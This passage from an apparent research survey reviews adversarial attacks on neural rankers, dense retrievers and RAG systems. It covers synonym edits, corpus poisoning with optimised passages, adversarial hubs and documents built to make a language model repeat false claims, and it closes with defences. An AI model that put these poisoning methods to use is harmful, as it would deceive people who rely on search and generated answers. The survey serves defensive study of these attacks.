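In the third row, replacing the first 50 words of a long document with random words raised two documents in three, which shows how easy this success criterion is to meet. An edit that shifted scores up or down purely by chance could raise up to about half of the documents, so a success rate near 50% is hard to interpret without a comparison with random edits. PRADA's success rates were well above that level. The lowest was 84.5%, for documents at ranks 11 to 20, which were the closest to the first page of results.

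### Promotion, the top ten and entry from outside

Moving a document from rank 60 to rank 55 is a success under PRADA's criterion, but not under a rule that requires entry to the top ten. A third rule applies to documents that the first-stage retriever has left out, and counts an attack as successful if the document enters the candidate set. The table applies all three rules to a system whose retriever returns 100 documents.

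| Move | Places gained | Ranks higher than before | Enters the top ten | Enters the retrieved 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 → 55 | 5 | Yes | No | Already inside |
| 12 → 9 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Already inside |
| 150 → 95 | 55 | Yes | No | Yes |

The smallest gain in rank puts a page in front of readers, while the largest, which moves a document to rank 95, is of no immediate use to an attacker who wants them. But the document at rank 95 has entered the top 100, a step that PRADA's experiments skip because they start from a ready-made list of 100 documents.

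Liu and colleagues made entry from outside the formal goal in their 2023 study. The document starts below rank *K*, the size of the retrieved set, and a perturbation *p* has to bring it in:

$$\mathrm{Rank}(q, d) > K, \quad \mathrm{Rank}(q, d \oplus p) \leq K \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \leq \epsilon$$

Here ε is again an upper limit on the change, set in the experiments as a maximum number of replaced words and a minimum similarity between each word and its replacement. The target is a dense retriever, and the ranks are positions in the whole corpus.

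Liu and colleagues adapted PRADA to this goal and compared it with their own attack, MCARA, allowing up to 50 word replacements per document. The table shows the percentage of documents that entered the top 100 retrieved, grouped by their starting rank.

| Attack | From ranks 101–200 | From ranks 201–1,000 | From below rank 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query terms repeated in the text | 88.1 | 58.0 | 35.8 |
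| PRADA | 74.7 | 43.1 | 33.0 |
| MCARA | 92.3 | 66.5 | 50.2 |

PRADA does worse than plain keyword stuffing at all three starting distances. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between rerankers and dense retrievers. Matches between individual words can decide a reranker's result, but a few well-chosen synonyms may barely change the single vector that a dense retriever computes for the whole document.

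MCARA therefore aims at the documents the retriever already returns. It groups their embeddings into five clusters, which stand for different topics, and uses the cluster centres as targets. It then looks for word changes that move the document's embedding towards these centres and away from its nearest neighbours outside the retrieved set. It takes synonyms from the retrieved documents and rejects those that make a sentence too unnatural.

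A successful MCARA attack can still leave a document far down the list. Of the documents that started at ranks 101 to 200, 92.3% entered the retriever's top 100, but only 43.5% entered its top ten. A reranker would then reorder the candidates, so an attacker whose page starts outside the candidate set has to succeed against both models.

### EMPRA and the top ten

EMPRA adds a sentence to a document without changing the original text. It starts from a sentence in the document and moves its embedding in 25 small steps towards the query, the top-ranked document, or the most similar sentence in that top-ranked document. A decoder then turns the result into text. EMPRA repeats this for every sentence, tries each new sentence at every position in the document, and keeps the version with the best average of two scores. One measures how well the sentence fits its surroundings, and the other is the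 relevance score from a ranking model the attacker controls.

Like PRADA, *EMPRA* formally aims to raise a document's rank while keeping a minimum similarity to the original, but it also reports entry to the top ten. For each of 1,000 test queries, the attacker chose five passages from ranks 51 to 100 and the five at ranks 996 to 1,000 of a reranked list. The table gives percentages.

| Attack | Ranks 51–100: rose | Reached top ten | Ranks 996–1,000: rose | Reached top ten |
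|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 77.9 | 3.5 | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting by GPT-4 | 94.1 | 65.0 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Query placed in front of the passage | 100.0 | 86.9 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| EMPRA, surrogate trained on the target's rankings | 99.9 | 95.6 | 99.9 | 64.9 |
| EMPRA, generic ranking model | 99.7 | 74.3 | 99.6 | 35.1 |

PRADA looks like a fairly strong attack on the passages at ranks 51 to 100 by the first criterion, but it almost always fails by the second. Its average gain was 23 places, enough to move a passage from rank 60 to rank 37. PRADA could replace at most 20 words, while EMPRA could add a sentence written for the purpose, so part of the difference in their results comes from the budget.

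*EMPRA*'s main result, that almost 96% of passages at ranks 51 to 100 reached the top ten, also depends on what the attacker knows. It required a surrogate trained on the target's ranked lists for 6,837 queries. When the surrogate was a ranking model trained only on public data, 74% to 85% of the passages reached the top ten, depending on the model. *EMPRA* describes the attack as independent of surrogates, but the attack uses one to select the best sentence from those it generates.

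Placing the query in front of the passage needs no model and was at least as successful as EMPRA with any of the four generic models, both from ranks 51 to 100 and from the bottom of the list. EMPRA's advantage in that setting is that its text is more natural. The added query raises the average perplexity of the passages at ranks 51 to 100 from 37.3 to 45.4, and a filter that looks for exact copies of queries could catch it.

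### One word

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) reduced the edit to a single word in *One Word is Enough*. They average the vectors of the words in the query and choose the word closest to that average, calling this word the query centre. One version of the attack puts this word at the start of the document. Another uses it to replace the most similar word in the text. A third, which needs access to the model, uses gradients to find 20 promising positions and inserts the word at the best one.

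As with PRADA, any rise in rank counts as a success. The table shows the results for 43 queries on two rerankers, including the average number of places gained. PRADA had access to the models' parameters here, which its original version doesn't need.

| Attack | BERT: success | Places gained | monoT5: success | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7% | 17.8 | 69.8% | 11.6 |
| Word at the start | 56.6% | 8.2 | 57.5% | 9.2 |
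| Most similar word replaced | 38.1% | 4.6 | 53.8% | 7.5 |
| Word at the best position | 91.0% | 13.0 | 65.2% | 11.8 |

On a second set of 54 queries, the two versions that don't need access to the model succeeded in 31% to 50% of cases. Karmakar and colleagues argue that even a success rate of around 50% is a practical risk. They don't compare the attack with inserting a random word, so it's unclear from the rate alone how much the choice of word matters. The documents' average gain of 2 to 9 places is better evidence, because random shifts should roughly cancel out.

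Documents at ranks 40 to 80 were the most vulnerable. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that documents near the top already have scores close to the maximum, and those near the bottom are too unrelated to the query for one word to help. A gain of 13 places moves a document from rank 60 to rank 47, where hardly anyone will see it. The gain could still matter if one later stage passes only its top 50 candidates to another model, because the document would then meet the entry criterion for the next stage.

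Karmakar and colleagues report over 97% similarity to the original, with averages of 0.96 to 0.98 in individual tests. The attack is among the smallest possible by this measure and by the share of words changed. But they didn't measure fluency or use human judges, and a reader might well notice a stray word at the start of a passage.

### What was the budget protecting?

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, dropped the requirement that changes be small or hard to notice. They studied two attacks. The first inserts the query, or its key terms, into an unrelated passage. The second inserts an unrelated or harmful sentence into a passage that answers the query.

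An attack succeeds if the passage ranks first or in the top five. Retrievers rank it among all passages in the corpus, and rerankers rank it among 100 candidates. Tamber and Lin also tested language models that rate a passage's relevance from 0 to 3. The table gives the percentage of passages that reached the top five or, for GPT-4o, a rating of at least 2.

| Inserted text | Retriever (BGE-large) | Reranker (MonoT5-large) | GPT-4o |
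|---|---|---|---|
| Query once, at the start of a random passage | 1.4 | 25.6 | 0.0 |
| Query three times, at the start of a random passage | 34.0 | 57.1 | 0.0 |
| Query three times, at the start of scrambled words | 73.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 |
| Random sentence, at the end of a relevant passage | 76.3 | 88.0 | 96.1 |

In the last row, the passages already ranked at or near the top, and the attack succeeds if they stay there with the new sentence in them. PRADA's criterion could never count this as a success for a passage in first place, since it can't rise any higher. Yet this attack may be more useful to someone who wants to spread a message, because readers will find the message inside a page that answers their question. Inserting hateful sentences instead of random ones usually didn't lower the success rate against retrievers and rerankers, and often raised it.

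The 96.1% for GPT-4o is less alarming than it looks, because the model's instructions assign a rating of 2 to an answer that may be "hidden amongst extraneous information". That fairly describes a good passage with one irrelevant sentence. Only 30.6% of the passages received a 3, the rating for a text devoted to the query.

Tamber and Lin's results help separate the purposes that a budget on text might serve. One purpose, as with images, is to keep the correct answer fixed, so that a higher rank is clearly the model's mistake. Scrambled words don't need a budget for this purpose, because they answer no question, however many copies of the query precede them. A model that ranks them in the top five has clearly made an error.

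The sentences that EMPRA adds draw on the top-ranked document, which may well contain the answer to the query, and a passage that gains part of the answer deserves a somewhat higher rank. The fidelity measures in *EMPRA* test whether the original content survives, but none of them tests whether the edited passage has become more relevant. Some of the 95.6% may therefore be passages that a fair judge would also have moved up. New relevance judgments for the edited passages are needed to determine how many.

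A perturbation budget can also preserve the attacker's own message. A seller who edits a product page needs the page to keep selling the product, but doesn't care whether 4% or 40% of the words are new. When an attacker adds a sentence to a relevant passage, only that sentence carries the message, and the rest of the passage serves to attract readers. High similarity to the original passage then measures how well the added sentence is hidden, not how much harm it does.

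The remaining purpose is concealment, and it does limit attackers, since a page that opens with the same question three times may put off readers and alert a spam filter. But as with a seller's own photo, readers usually have no earlier version to compare it with, so the text only has to look like something a person would publish. Fluency scores and human judges can at least partly measure that, but the number of replaced words can't.

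## Adding new documents (2023–2026)

Anyone can post on Reddit or put up a web page, and a search engine may then add the new text to its corpus. An attacker who publishes new text has no original document to stay close to, so limits on changed words or lost similarity don't apply. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines a threat model for this kind of attack, which it calls corpus poisoning. The attacker adds a set of passages $\mathcal{A}$ to a corpus $\mathcal{C}$. The budget is the number of added passages, which must be far smaller than the number already in the corpus.

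They also changed what counts as success. Wu and colleagues scored each PRADA document on the query it was edited for. Zhong and colleagues score the whole system on queries the attacker has never seen. The attack succeeds on a query *q* if at least one planted passage appears among the top *k* results:

$$\mathcal{A} \cap \mathrm{Top}_k(q,\; \mathcal{C} \cup \mathcal{A}) \neq \emptyset$$

They set *k* to 20. An attack can succeed here with nineteen of the twenty results unchanged, whereas *QAIR* required every old result to disappear.

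### One passage for many queries

The attacker needs passages that score well on a wide range of queries. The retrievers in these experiments score a passage by the product of its embedding and the query's, so the attacker looks for the passage *a* with the highest average score over a set of training queries *Q*:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E_q(q)^{\top} E_p(a')$$

The search uses a method called HotFlip and starts from a random passage in the corpus. At each step it picks one token (a word or part of a word), uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would raise the average most, and swaps in a better one. After 5,000 steps, the passage is a string of 50 mostly unrelated tokens. Because one passage can't suit every query, the attacker groups training queries with similar embeddings and writes one passage for each group.

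The table shows the percentage of unseen queries with a planted passage in the top 20. The queries come from Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from 2.7 million Wikipedia passages.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
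| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

Of the five retrievers, only Contriever was trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages. The other four are supervised and much harder to attack. With 500 planted passages, under 0.02% of the corpus, the success rate reached at least 50% for all five.

This means that for at least half of the unseen questions, a nonsense passage appeared in the top 20. The rate doesn't measure how often the passage reached the first few places or whether the right answer still ranked above it. These passages also carried no message. When Zhong and colleagues started each passage with a fixed conspiracy slogan, the success rate on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. They conclude that users would see the slogan after two or three queries, but this assumes that users read all twenty results.

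The attacker also has to know the retriever. Passages written for one model succeeded on less than 0.5% of queries with a similar model and never with a model from a different family. The attack had no effect on BM25, the word-matching formula, even with passages optimised for it, the best of which was one common word repeated fifty times.

### Counting passages or measuring their share

Papers often give the budget as a share of the corpus, which makes the same attack look smaller on a larger corpus. Zhong and colleagues added 50 passages written for Contriever and Natural Questions to other collections. The table gives these 50 passages as a share of each collection, calculated from its size.

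| Collection | Passages in the corpus | Share planted | Success in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 8,600 | 0.58% | 69.6% |
| SCIDOCS | 25,000 | 0.20% | 76.1% |
| FiQA | 57,000 | 0.09% | 94.1% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 0.001% | 100.0% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 0.0006% | 95.3% |

The planted passages' share of the collection falls about a thousandfold from the top of the table to the bottom, yet the success rate is higher in the large collections. The collections also have different kinds of queries, so size may not be the reason, but the table gives no evidence that a small share weakens the attack. To enter the top 20, a planted passage only has to outrank the passage in 20th place. Adding a million passages on unrelated subjects would shrink the attacker's share without changing which passage ranks 20th. The number of planted passages is also a better measure of the attacker's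 effort, since the attacker has to write and publish each one.

### Repeating the experiment

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code, mostly with five random seeds, and found the results largely reproducible. With ten passages on Natural Questions, the success rate was 97.2% on Contriever (98.1% in the original) and 14.3% on ANCE (14.7% in the original).

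Contriever-ms was the exception. One passage succeeded on 48.4% of queries, where the original reported 0.5%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error, but their other five results for this model were also higher than the original ones, so a single typing error can't explain the difference. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, they measured 95.3% instead of 34.9%. Contriever-ms looks far more robust than Contriever on that collection in the original figures, but almost equally vulnerable in the new ones.

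They also cut the time to write a passage from four hours to fifteen minutes. A passage's average dot product with many queries equals its dot product with the average query, so the attack only needs to compute one dot product. For example, a passage with the embedding (3, 1) has dot products of 3 and 1 with the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average 2. Its dot product with the average query, (0.5, 0.5), is also 2.

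When the attacker adds only one passage, the faster version's success depends heavily on the random starting passage. Its success rate on Contriever-ms averaged 44.6% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 21.2 points, so a single run is weak evidence of how vulnerable the model is.

### Three levels of knowledge about the queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, give the attacker two aims. Visibility means getting a planted passage into the top results for as many of the intended queries as possible. Informativeness means that the passage carries a message the attacker has chosen. With *B* for the largest number of passages allowed, the visibility goal is

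$$\max_{\mathcal{A}} \; \Pr_{q \sim D}\left[\mathcal{A} \cap \mathrm{Top}_k(q,\; \mathcal{C} \cup \mathcal{A}) \neq \emptyset\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{A}| \leq B.$$

The event in the brackets is Zhong and colleagues' success condition. The new element is *D*, the distribution of queries the attacker cares about. Ben-Tov and Sharif give 10⁻⁵ of the corpus as an example budget, which would be 88 passages in MS MARCO. The attacker has the retriever's parameters but can't read the corpus.

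The GASLITE attack puts the message at the start of each passage and adds 100 optimised tokens after it. It was tested on nine retrievers at three levels of knowledge about *D*, using MS MARCO and the top ten results.

| The attacker knows | Passages added | Test queries | Success in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | 50 known queries, attacked one at a time | 100% on all nine retrievers |
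| The topic and some sample queries | 10 | Unseen queries on the same topic, for eight topics | Over 50% on average for six of the nine |
| Only a broad sample of queries | 100 | About 7,000 unseen queries on any subject | 5% to 20% for most |

When the attacker knew the query, the passage always ranked first. The message alone never reached the top ten, but filling the rest of the passage with copies of the query got it there for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. Plain keyword stuffing therefore accounts for much of the attack's success in this setting.

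Ben-Tov and Sharif consider the middle level the most realistic, because someone spreading a rumour about a public figure wants to reach people who search for that figure. Ten passages are about 0.0001% of MS MARCO, close to a tenth of their example budget. If an attack only had to reach the top 100 instead of the top ten, the success rate would be close to 100% for all nine retrievers.

When the attacker knew least, one passage achieved nothing, and even 100 passages did worse than ten aimed at a single topic. The method of Zhong and colleagues reached less than 6% in the same test, partly because it optimises a list of tokens, while a search engine receives text and splits it into tokens itself. For example, if the optimiser chooses the adjacent tokens "note" and "book", the search engine may read them as the single token "notebook", which gives the passage a different embedding from the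 one the attacker prepared. GASLITE discards token lists that change when they are converted to text and split into tokens again.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested whether a better optimiser would help by inserting the ideal embeddings directly, without finding text to produce them, much as Yuan and colleagues searched with ideal hash codes. With ten passages per topic, GASLITE achieved most of the success of the ideal embeddings. Attackers with broad goals would therefore gain more from adding passages than from improving each one.

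### Poisoning without any queries

An attacker with no sample queries can target the corpus's own passages instead. Li and colleagues grouped a corpus's passages by their embeddings and wrote one adversarial passage for the centre of each group. Adding passages equal to 0.01% of the corpus gave top-20 success rates above 80% on both Contriever models, but had little effect on the DPR models or on Dragon+, a newer retriever. This budget is about six passages in FiQA but less than one in ArguAna, which has 8,674 passages, so adding even one passage to ArguAna exceeds it.

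Contriever's weakness seems to come from the length of its embeddings. It scores passages by dot product, which grows with the lengths of the two embeddings as well as with how closely their directions agree. On ArguAna, Contriever's embeddings of normal passages had an average length of 1.69, compared with 8.51 for planted ones. For a query embedding of length 1, a relevant passage with an embedding of length 1.69 and a cosine of 0.8 scores 1.35. A planted passage with an embedding of length 8.51 and a cosine of only 0.2 scores 1.70 and ranks higher. Under Dragon+, the embeddings of planted passages were only 8% longer than those of normal ones. Ranking by cosine similarity ignores length, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found retrievers that use it less vulnerable overall.

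*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) creates new documents that each imitate the embedding of an existing one. The attackers train a model to recover a document's words from its embeddings. For each target document, a small network alters these embeddings so that they stay close to the original but decode into different words. The search engine treats the resulting text much like the target, although it is mostly nonsense to a reader.

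They define the attack success rate as the share of queries for which the planted document ranks above the lowest-ranked relevant document. In their main test, they took the top document for each of up to 100 queries and planted an imitation of it. The table gives all rates as percentages and includes a crude baseline that adds random noise to the embeddings.

| Collection | Relevant documents per query | Success rate | In the top ten | Noise: success rate | Noise: in the top 50 |
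|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL 19 | 95.4 | 98.4 | 43.4 | 73.5 | 4.6 |
| Natural Questions | 1.2 | 41.7 | 49.0 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Quora | 1.6 | 4.3 | 32.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

A query with 95 relevant documents will usually have at least one far down the list, and a planted document succeeds if it ranks above that one. Random noise therefore counts as successful on 73.5% of the TREC queries, although its documents reach the top 50 for only 4.6%. On Quora, where most queries have one or two relevant documents near the top, the success rate is far below the rate at which planted documents reach the top ten. The collections' order of vulnerability would therefore depend on which measure is used.

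Li, Lupart and colleagues argue that imperceptibility is "neither required nor feasible" here, because the attack works only when a user opens a top result and finds it useless. Some planted documents may still be useful to the user. Li, Lupart and colleagues used a language model to compare the planted TREC documents with the originals, and it labelled about a quarter as expressing the same information.

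### Adversarial hubs

Some items in an embedding space happen to lie close to many queries that have nothing to do with them. Researchers call such items hubs. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, create them on purpose, mainly for systems that find pictures from a written description. The attacker takes a picture $g$, such as an advertisement, and alters it to bring its embedding close to $c$, the average embedding of 100 sample queries:

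$$\max_{\delta} \; \cos\left(E(g + \delta),\, c\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

The attacker then adds the altered picture to the gallery. The budget for added items is one, and the budget for changes to each pixel value is usually 16/255.

In a gallery of 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, one such hub ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. ImageBind, the model used here, places pictures and captions in separate regions of the space. The average cosine similarity between a picture and its own caption is 0.311, while a hub aimed at the centre of the captions has an average similarity of 0.392 with all the captions.

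Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the pixel limit. The picture must still show what the attacker wants to show, and viewers shouldn't notice anything odd. The first reason would allow much larger changes than 16/255. The second is weak when nobody has seen the unaltered picture, as with a seller's own photograph. They drop the limit for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the search. The table shows the limit's effect as a percentage of the 25,000 captions.

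| Limit ε | Hub in first place | Hub in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 62.8 | 96.4 |
| 16/255 | 85.1 | 99.0 |
| 32/255 | 90.5 | 99.4 |
| 64/255 | 91.5 | 99.5 |

Halving the standard limit lowers the success rate by more than 20 points when the hub must rank first, but by less than three points when it only has to rank in the top ten.

An attacker can also aim a hub at a narrower set of queries. Zhang and colleagues sorted the captions into 1,000 groups with similar embeddings and made a hub for a single group. It came first for every caption in the group and for 8.6% of unrelated ones. These narrow hubs are also harder to stop. One defence keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the scores of items that rank highly for too many of them. It reduced the first-place rate of the general hub from 85.1% to 0%, but that of the narrow hub only from 100% to 95.3%. The operator must also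 recompute these scores whenever the gallery changes.

### Hiding a document

A planted item also pushes each item ranked below it down by one place. When Zhang and colleagues added a hub to the MS COCO gallery, the share of captions whose own picture came first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with the right picture in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. To push a document from third place out of the top ten, an attacker has to place eight items above it for every query that might retrieve it. Hiding a document this way therefore takes a larger count budget than promoting one.

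An attacker who can alter the document itself, usually its author, doesn't need to add items. Suppose a company has to publish a safety recall but hopes that few customers will find it. The company doesn't know what customers will type, so it can't aim to rank the notice below particular documents for a particular query. It would have to move the notice's embedding away from every query about the fault, which is the opposite of making a hub. The notice must still announce the recall, and a regulator may check what it says, so the similarity budgets for edited documents apply again.

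### When the answer has to change

In RAG, the user may never look at the retrieved documents. A planted document has to reach the language model and then change what it writes. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, put both conditions into the attacker's goal. For a fact that the attacker wants to replace with a false claim $f'$, the best document *d* maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\, I_{ret}(q, d) \cdot I_{gen}(q, f', d) \,\right],$$

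where $I_{ret}$ is 1 if the system retrieves *d* among the top *k*, and $I_{gen}$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the false claim. The product is 1 only if both happen. The attacker may add a single document and doesn't know the queries, the retriever or the language model.

The attack, also called MIRAGE, starts from a genuine document on the subject. A language model rewrites it to include the false claim and questions that different kinds of users might ask. It then revises the text repeatedly, using a surrogate retriever and a surrogate language model to see which version does best.

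Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections with *k* = 5. The table compares MIRAGE with three earlier attacks on two of these collections, BioASQ (biomedical articles) and TiEBe (news events).

| Attack | BioASQ: retrieved | Answer changed | Both | TiEBe: retrieved | Answer changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 75.7 | 78.3 | 59.3 | 100.0 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| PoisonedRAG-B | 69.6 | 56.3 | 39.2 | 99.9 | 54.4 | 54.3 |
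| PARADOX | 38.8 | 65.0 | 25.2 | 93.3 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Prompt injection | 59.6 | 38.9 | 23.2 | 98.6 | 27.0 | 26.6 |

The published tables don't include the "both" columns, which can be calculated by multiplying the other two if "answer changed" covers only trials in which the system retrieved the document. MIRAGE's exact "answer changed" figure on BioASQ supports this reading, because 78.34% matches 593 of the 757 retrieved trials, whereas a percentage of all 1,000 trials would have at most one decimal place. On this reading, MIRAGE changed 59% of answers across all 1,000 trials.

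The joint rates are much lower when one document has to change the answers about any of the facts in its source. In that setting, MIRAGE reached 18.8% on BioASQ and 15.7% on TiEBe. On FinQA, a collection of financial reports, it reached 17.3%, close to the 16.8% of PoisonedRAG-B, which simply attaches likely queries to the text.

The result also depends on the judge. The 78.34% comes from a language model that compared each answer with the false claim. A smaller model trained to recognise whether one text implies another gave only 10.44% on the same collection, slightly less than it gave for PoisonedRAG-B. Chen and colleagues checked both judges against human labels on TiEBe, and the language model matched those labels far better. They report no such check on BioASQ, where the gap between the two judges is largest.

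### Why the two rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a system retrieves the planted document for 80 of 100 test questions. In a separate test, researchers give the language model the document for all 100 questions, and 60 answers change. If retrieval and answer changes were independent, the attack would succeed on 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 48 questions. If the system retrieves the document for all 60 questions whose answers change, the attack succeeds on 60. If the 20 questions where the system doesn't retrieve the document are all among those 60, the attack succeeds on only 40.

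The two rates can rise together, because when a question closely matches the planted document, the system can retrieve that document more easily and may also answer from it more easily. The rates can also move in opposite directions, as they do in MIRAGE's results on BioASQ when the system retrieves more documents.

| Documents retrieved (*k*) | Planted document retrieved | Answer changed once retrieved | Both |
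|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

A longer list includes the planted document more often, but also includes more genuine documents that contradict it, so the joint rate hardly changes. Someone who measured the effect on answers at *k* = 5 and the retrieval rate at *k* = 20 would calculate a joint rate of 74.5%, almost 15 points too high.

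The attacker faces the same conflict when writing the document. Before Chen and colleagues rewarded drafts for misleading the surrogate language model, the system retrieved the document in 80.3% of trials and the joint rate was 49.3%. Adding the reward lowered retrieval to 75.7% but raised the joint rate to 59.3%, so ranking the two attacks by retrieval alone would favor the attack with the lower joint rate.

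### What "targeted" now means

In image search, a targeted attack makes the system return results that the attacker has chosen. Attackers who plant documents almost always choose the result, and authors have started to use "targeted" for other choices. Zhong and colleagues write of "targeted misinformation" when each passage carries a fixed message, whatever the query. Zhang and colleagues use "targeted" for hubs aimed at queries on a chosen subject. In Chen and colleagues' "fact-level targeting", the attacker chooses a fact and the false answer that questions about it should receive.

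The same attack can therefore be targeted under one definition and indiscriminate under another. Suppose an advertiser plants a picture of a phone and wants it to appear in as many searches as possible. Xiao and Wang count a planted advertisement among their "targeted" attacks on hash codes because the attacker has decided what users will see. Zhang and colleagues would call it indiscriminate, since the attacker has not decided which users will see it.

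The change also affects measurement. A t-mAP score measures how much of the list carries the attacker's label, so it would barely change if a planted document took one place out of twenty, although that document may be enough to change the answer in a RAG system. A success rate for chosen queries should be reported with how often the document appears in other searches, like the 8.6% for the narrow hub. The success rate alone can't distinguish a document that appears only for the chosen queries from one that appears for every query.

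### Do naturalness filters restore a quality budget?

Most HotFlip passages are gibberish, so a search engine can look for them. One filter removes any passage whose perplexity is above some threshold τ, which gives the attacker a limit on quality as well as on number:

$$\mathrm{Perplexity}(a) \leq \tau \quad \text{for every } a \in \mathcal{A}$$

Unlike a similarity budget, this perplexity limit requires no original for comparison and is set by the defender. Its strictness depends on how many genuine passages the defender is willing to lose. Ben-Tov and Sharif set τ at the highest perplexity of any genuine passage, so that the filter never removes one. A single garbled but genuine page can therefore raise the limit for every attacker. A stricter filter that wrongly removed 0.1% of genuine passages would delete about 8,800 from MS MARCO to catch ten planted ones.

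At the lenient setting, the perplexity filter stopped the standard GASLITE passages, but versions adapted to evade it kept most of their success on E5, the retriever in this test. These versions used fewer optimised tokens or penalised high perplexity during the search. A filter on embedding length did better. On Contriever-ms, the adapted attack reached the top ten for only 9.6% of unseen queries after filtering, because shortening the planted passages' embeddings to pass the filter also lowered their scores. This defence is less effective in systems that rank by cosine similarity, where an attacker gains nothing from longer embeddings.

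Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a text makes sense. Li, Lupart and colleagues produced documents with an average perplexity of 189 on TREC DL 19, compared with 6,033 for HotFlip. On Quora, their documents were hard to distinguish from genuine top-ranked ones with a perplexity filter, even though they were meant to be useless to readers.

MIRAGE documents are ordinary prose containing a false claim. Chen and colleagues measure stealth by asking a language model to rank documents from all seven attacks by fluency and coherence. On BioASQ, MIRAGE ranked slightly below PoisonedRAG-B, despite the work that went into hiding its queries in the text. The ranking can't show whether any document would pass a particular filter. Even a perfect fluency filter would accept a well-written falsehood, so this attacker's remaining budget is still the number of documents.

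### Trials on working software

Researchers have tried some of these attacks on software that people use, though on corpora they controlled. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, a chat application with RAG, and added ten GASLITE passages with a negative message about the main character. They had written the passages for MS MARCO queries about Harry Potter, and the application split and recombined the text before storing it. When asked 20 new questions, the application retrieved a planted passage among its top three results for 13 of them and gave an answer hostile to the character for 7. Without optimised tokens, the message was retrieved once and changed no answers.

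This attacker's knowledge is plausible because OpenWebUI's default embedding model is public. The corpus of seven novels is less typical because it contains little text that would contradict the planted opinion, while a question about a medicine or an election may retrieve several documents that contradict a false claim.

A second trial by Ben-Tov and Sharif included such competition. They invented a phone brand and planted ten advertisements for it in MS MARCO, alongside 200 new passages promoting real brands. The advertisements never reached the top ten without optimisation. With GASLITE's tokens added, the brand appeared there for 76.2% of unseen questions about buying a phone, about as often as the iPhone, which almost 115,000 passages mention. The iPhone's own share fell only from 77.5% to 75.0%. But the advertising text made the phone look bad, with lines about deleted photos and alarms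 at 3 a.m. The visibility goal requires only an appearance in the top ten, but a real seller would also need the reader to want the phone.

Attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker knew less about the model. Zhang and colleagues attacked an image search application from Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings, using a related public model as the surrogate. One planted picture came first for 7.5% of queries and entered the top five for 31.7%. The gallery held only 200 bird photographs, so a picture ranked at random would reach the top five about 2.5% of the time. The planted picture did far better than chance, but it also made up 0.5% of the gallery, equivalent to 44,000 passages in MS MARCO.

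## Adversarial training and certified guarantees for text retrieval (2022–2026)

Most defences for text rankers target the attack in PRADA, where the attacker replaces words with synonyms in a document already in the candidate list. Some researchers train the ranker on documents edited this way. Others try to prove that no edit within the budget can succeed.

### Edited words or shifted embeddings

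Adversarial training on word substitutions requires attacking the ranker during training. For each document, the attack searches for synonyms that raise the score, which requires scoring many versions of the same text. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) considered this too slow to repeat at every training step, so they used random synonyms in their baseline.

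A faster method perturbs the word embeddings instead of the words. One gradient gives the direction for every word at once, so a step of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds roughly one forward and backward pass. *Adversarial Sampling and Training for Semi-Supervised Information Retrieval* (2018) already described adversarial examples for retrieval as small perturbation vectors added to a model's input. By 2023, researchers had trained several neural retrievers with FGSM and found that it improved results on ordinary queries, on unfamiliar collections and on queries with typos. An attacker does not choose these typos, and Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, accordingly describe that work as a study of effectiveness rather than adversarial robustness.

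Training on shifted embeddings is faster but less realistic. Suppose "doctor" has the embedding (1, 0) and its nearest synonym, "physician", has (0.8, 0.6), a distance of 0.63. If training shifts embeddings by at most 0.1, it never reaches "physician" or any other word, so the model isn't trained on the edit an attacker would make. A limit of 0.7 would include "physician", but also a large region of points that no text can produce. Neither limit covers inserted words, because shifting the existing embeddings doesn't add a word.

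### Perturbation-invariant adversarial training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, start by splitting the ranking error into two parts. The natural error is the share of documents that the model puts at the wrong rank. The boundary error is the share that it ranks correctly but that a permitted synonym substitution can lift by at least one place. The robust error is their sum:

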